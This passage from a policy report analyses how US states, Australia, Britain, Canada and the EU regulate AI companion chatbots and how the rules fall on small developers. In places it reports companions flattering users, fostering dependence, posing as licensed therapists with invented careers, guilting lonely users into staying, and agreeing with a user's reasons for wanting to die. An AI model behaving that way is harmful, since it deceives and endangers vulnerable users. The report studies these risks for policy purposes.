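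The only exemption for small companies is from independent child-safety audits. These audits are required from 2029, but operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Most dedicated companion companies probably earn far less than that, so until 2032 the audits would apply mainly to the makers of general assistants, most of which did better than companion apps in crisis tests.

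A small company can avoid most of the remaining duties by barring children, but it must then check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. The rules on flattery, romance and dependence protect only users under 18.

### Therapy and professional titles

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. The stated purpose of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* is to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy and to protect consumers from, among other things, "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". According to the official synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), the bill that became the act, nobody may offer or advertise therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative and supplementary work, according to *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy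 in Illinois* (2025), a release by the state's licensing department, IDFPR. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

The ban's reach depends on what counts as therapy. The act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. "Improve" could describe almost any sympathetic conversation, but a company that sells a companion app as a friend could reasonably argue that it offers no such service. The act exempts religious counselling and peer support, but the peer-support exemption would not cover an app because it applies to people with experience of mental illness or recovery from addiction.

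Nevada prohibits AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental-health care. Utah permits mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. It also restricts advertising in conversations and the sale of users' health information. Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont have since passed laws on mental-health bots, and at least eight states now have them.

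Several companion laws contain a similar rule. Hawaii's bars companions from posing as mental-health professionals, according to Hawaii Public Radio's *Green approves bills that crack down on artificial intelligence* (2026). Colorado's also covers other licensed professions, including dietitians and attorneys. All of these rules apply to small developers, and a lightly tuned model could easily break them, since models given a professional role tend to invent a career to match. A developer can reduce the risk by not offering therapist characters, but if users can write their own personas, someone also has to find and remove the therapists they create.

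The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. An app that claims to treat depression can therefore need the agency's authorisation, while one that promises companionship generally does not. When the agency's digital-health advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, it had authorised none. California's Adam's Law also makes this distinction, forbidding a companion to diagnose or treat a child unless it is designed for that purpose and regulated as a medical device.

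Somewhat perversely, a developer who carefully trains a model for mental-health work, and says so, takes on more legal duties than one who tunes a model for romance and lets lonely people use it as a therapist.

### Who enforces these laws

The table compares the main provisions on enforcement.

| Law | Who can act | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
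| California, SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
| California, Adam's Law | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence, $15,000 if intentional |
| California, Adam's Law | A harmed child or the child's parent | Actual damages and legal fees |
| Hawaii | Attorney general | Civil penalties |

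These sums could ruin a small company. If a developer negligently left 200 Californian children without the required safeguards, the maximum penalty would be $1 million. But someone has to notice the violation first, and an operator with no assets or office in the state is hardly worth suing. Attorneys general have few staff to examine hundreds of small apps, and private lawsuits partly make up for this.

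So far, public enforcement has concentrated on large companies. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven of them, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The inquiry is a study, not an allegation that any company broke the law, and it included no small developers.

Kentucky's attorney general filed the first state lawsuit against Character.AI in January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, the suit alleges that the app exposes children to sexual conduct, exploitation and substance abuse. Pennsylvania sued later that year over characters that presented themselves as licensed professionals. Neither case appears to have reached a final judgment.

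Character.AI's bankruptcy complicates both private lawsuits and state enforcement. A bankruptcy filing normally halts the lawsuits, while a state can usually continue a case to enforce its consumer-protection laws. But a state that wins a penalty generally has to claim the money alongside the other creditors. A buyer who reopened the service to minors would itself become an operator and, from July 2027, would have to follow Adam's Law in California.

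### What Australia's regulator learned

American authorities have published little about the models inside companion apps. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, obtained more information by using its power to demand answers. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports how Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi described their practices between July and September 2025. The table shows what kinds of models each used, as a percentage of all its models.

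| App | Company's own | Commercial, unmodified | Commercial, already tuned | Tuned by the open-source community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai | 44 | 22 | 33 | 0 |
| Character.AI | 33 | 0 | 52 | 15 |
| Chub AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Nomi | 17 | 67 | 0 | 17 |

These categories do not show how much post-training a model had. The regulator uses "commercial baseline" for a model in the form its maker sold it, which is not necessarily a base model. The percentages also count a safety classifier or a voice model the same as the model that writes the conversation. Nomi's maker had left the origin of its proprietary model open, but it said in its answers that it did no pretraining for the model, so it must have started from somebody else's. Chub AI had further tuned 56% of its community models itself, and it did not check the tuning data for self-harm material for any of them.

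The companies with few or no safety staff had weak safeguards. Character.AI had 37 people working on safety and Chai had the equivalent of 6.5. Nomi, with seven employees in total, and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff. During the period, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a message, although Chai also told the regulator that a separate model offered resources in such cases. New York began requiring these referrals about five weeks after the period ended.

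Nomi said that its model learned during training to detect distress and responded to it more intuitively than a separate tool would. The audit of Ash suggests that a well-trained model can do this, but Nomi offered no measurements. The company did not check users' messages for self-harm on half of its models, including the proprietary one. eSafety did not test any of the companies' claims.

In response to the demands, Chub AI withdrew from Australia, Character.AI ended chat for Australian users under 18, and Chai stopped offering free access. Australia's final codes on age-restricted material took effect in March 2026. They require age checks on the riskiest features and cover AI companions of any size, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach. Because the codes regulate the service, a company can comply by keeping children out without changing its model.

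### Britain, Canada and the European Union

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users can encounter content from other users. A character platform where people share their creations is in the last group, so it must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including encouragement of suicide. If children are likely to use it, it must also protect them from material that promotes self-harm. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

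A private companion app may fall outside all three categories, and therefore outside the act, if each user talks only to their own character and the app neither searches the web nor generates pornographic images. Sexual conversation can also fall outside the pornography rules, which exclude text-only material. In February 2026 the British government promised to bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content. Those duties would cover encouragement of suicide, but not necessarily the gradual reinforcement of a user's hopelessness.

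Canada's Safe Social Media bill, introduced in June 2026, would create a regulator for social media and AI chatbots, McLauchlan (2026) reports in *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide*. Chatbot makers would have to build in crisis intervention for self-harm, suicide and violence or face penalties.

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in regulating models separately from the systems built on them. Someone who retrains a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new model and take on its maker's duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold by the amount of computation:

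C_tuning > C_original / 3

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is roughly 6ND for a model with N weights trained on D tokens. Suppose a developer tunes a model with eight billion weights that was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens. Because N is the same for both rounds of training, the developer would cross the threshold only by tuning on more than 5 trillion tokens. Training twice on 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would use 20 million tokens, or 1/250,000 of that amount.

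Light tuning therefore almost never makes a developer a model provider, even if it removes most of the model's refusals. If a developer did become one, its duties for an ordinary model would be limited mainly to documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data. Only providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks.

The same developer is still the provider of an AI system, the app. Since August 2026 it has had to design the app so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and it bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation. A companion app that makes lonely users feel guilty for leaving might come close to breaching that ban, but a regulator would have to prove significant harm or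 its likelihood.

The EU's new product liability directive may matter more to someone who retrains a model. It applies to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats medically recognised psychological injury as damage. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer. No court has yet decided whether tuning away a model's safety training is a substantial modification, but it fits that description much better than it fits a threshold of 5 trillion tokens.

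### Model licences

The makers of open models can set their own conditions. Meta's policy for its Llama 3 models forbids using them to promote suicide or self-harm, to practise a profession without a licence, or to represent their output as human-generated. The conditions also bind people who build on the models, so they apply to tuned versions of Llama 3.3 such as Euryale. A companion that claims to be a licensed human therapist would break at least two of these conditions.

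Many other open models carry no such conditions. GPT-J, the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models and several DeepSeek models have Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which allow people to use and modify them for almost any purpose. A developer who finds Meta's terms inconvenient can choose one of these models instead.

Even when a model's licence sets conditions, its maker seems not to enforce them. There is no well-known case of a model maker suing a companion app over its licence or publicly withdrawing permission from one. The maker of a downloadable model cannot see who is running it, and it gains little by suing a tiny company. A user harmed by the app generally cannot enforce the developer's contract with Meta.

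### A two-person company

Suppose two people tune a Llama model on a few thousand affectionate conversations, with no safety examples. Their app gives each user a private companion that remembers earlier chats and sends messages such as "I miss you". Users must tick a box saying they are 18. The users live in California, Illinois and Britain.

Under California law, the two founders are operators. They must publish a crisis protocol, use a filter that triggers a helpline referral, have some control over the character's replies about suicide, and warn that AI companions may not suit some minors. If the character can pass for a person, they must also notify users that it is an AI. From July 2027, they must file annual reports.

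The age tick-box will not be enough under Adam's Law. The founders can use age signals from phones and app stores to keep children out, or they can treat every user as a child. The second option would end the romance, the memory and the "I miss you" messages, so they would almost certainly choose the first. They would then have no obligations under the rules on flattery and emotional reliance.

If a user in California sends ten suicidal messages in one night and the filter misses them all, the company could face a claim under SB 243. The statute does not specify whether this would count as ten violations, one or, because the company did maintain a protocol, none. If the user was injured as a result, the minimum damages could be $10,000, $1,000 or nothing.

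Illinois is not one of the 12 states with a companion law, so the founders don't have to provide a specific crisis protocol for its residents. Their main risk there is the state's ban on AI therapy. They could be fined for each violation if their advertising promises relief from depression or the companion introduces itself as a counsellor. Removing those claims would greatly reduce the risk and leave the model unchanged.

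In Britain the app may fall outside the Online Safety Act, which has a gap for private chatbots. If the founders add a gallery where users share characters, the Act would apply, and the two of them would have to produce written risk assessments and a system for removing illegal content. Adding this small feature would therefore bring more regulation than tuning a model without safety examples.

This company could comply with the law most cheaply by having an age check, a filter, a few notices and careful advertising. Its companion could still tell an isolated adult that nobody else understands them. None of the specific duties in the three places clearly forbids that reply, though it might support a lawsuit if it led to harm.

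### Exemptions

Companies have helped to shape these laws. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described six strikingly similar bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots that were part of another service, which could have excluded popular chatbots from Google and Meta. The bills also limited who could sue and when a company had to treat a user as a minor. Google publicly supported three of them. It did not answer questions about its role in drafting them, and a trade group that includes Google said it had seen no model bill. In September, McQue reported that technology companies were trying to write safety rules that exempted some of their main products.

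Five of the six states have since passed a companion law, though not always in the form the companies first supported. Nebraska passed its law through a different bill. Hawaii's legislators replaced the central definition before the final vote, and their law is the only one of the 12 with no exception for business chatbots or other narrow uses.

California's bills also became weaker as they moved through the legislature. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 243 lost its third-party audit requirement, gained exemptions for smart speakers and video games, and lost some supporters as a result. Successive CalMatters summaries (2026) show that earlier versions of Adam's Law included a general duty to ensure that a companion posed no unreasonable risk to minors, and allowed families to seek punitive damages. The final version, which OpenAI supported, has neither provision.

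An exemption for chatbots inside larger services doesn't help a small developer with a stand-alone companion app. It mostly helps companies whose models have been through full post-training. Nobody has to show that an embedded chatbot is safe before it qualifies, so the exemption may not reliably direct attention to riskier products. The 13-year-old in the lawsuit over Gemini, for example, allegedly encountered the chatbot inside a search engine.

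### Product, model or neither

Supporters of regulating the product argue that the company offering a chatbot chooses its model, persona, filters and business model, and should be held responsible for the result. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law that more than 70 organisations have endorsed, compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire. This approach fits the evidence that harm depends on the combination of model and prompt, but it relies on the people least able to do the work. Industry opponents of Adam's Law told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the costs would fall hardest on startups.

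Regulating the model would put the burden on a few well-funded companies, whose improvements would reach every app built on their models. This is attractive for closed models because the maker can monitor how developers use them and cut off those who break the rules. It works badly for open models, because even harmless tuning can weaken their refusals and the maker cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A law could require makers to build models whose safety training survives tuning, but nobody has shown that they can do this reliably.

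Others would add no special rules. Existing laws on negligence, product defects and deceptive advertising already apply to chatbots, and Character.AI argued that free speech protects its characters' words. Age checks reduce everyone's privacy, and Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that no way of verifying a minor's age avoids being "privacy invasive". Restrictions may also push users towards sites with fewer safeguards, as the developer Rudolf Fancsiki predicted. But relying on existing law means relying on lawsuits, which come after the harm, take years and often end in settlements that don't establish the cause.

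Much of this disagreement depends on whether regulators can test a finished app cheaply. If they can, the law could set a standard for how a companion responds to a simulated user in crisis and leave the choice of model to the developer. MIRROR-Eval automated both the users and the judge, which suggests that testing is affordable, but the judge's mistakes would matter far more if fines depended on its verdicts. Under current laws, regulators can more easily check whether an app displays a helpline banner than whether the companion is agreeing with a user's reasons for wanting to die.
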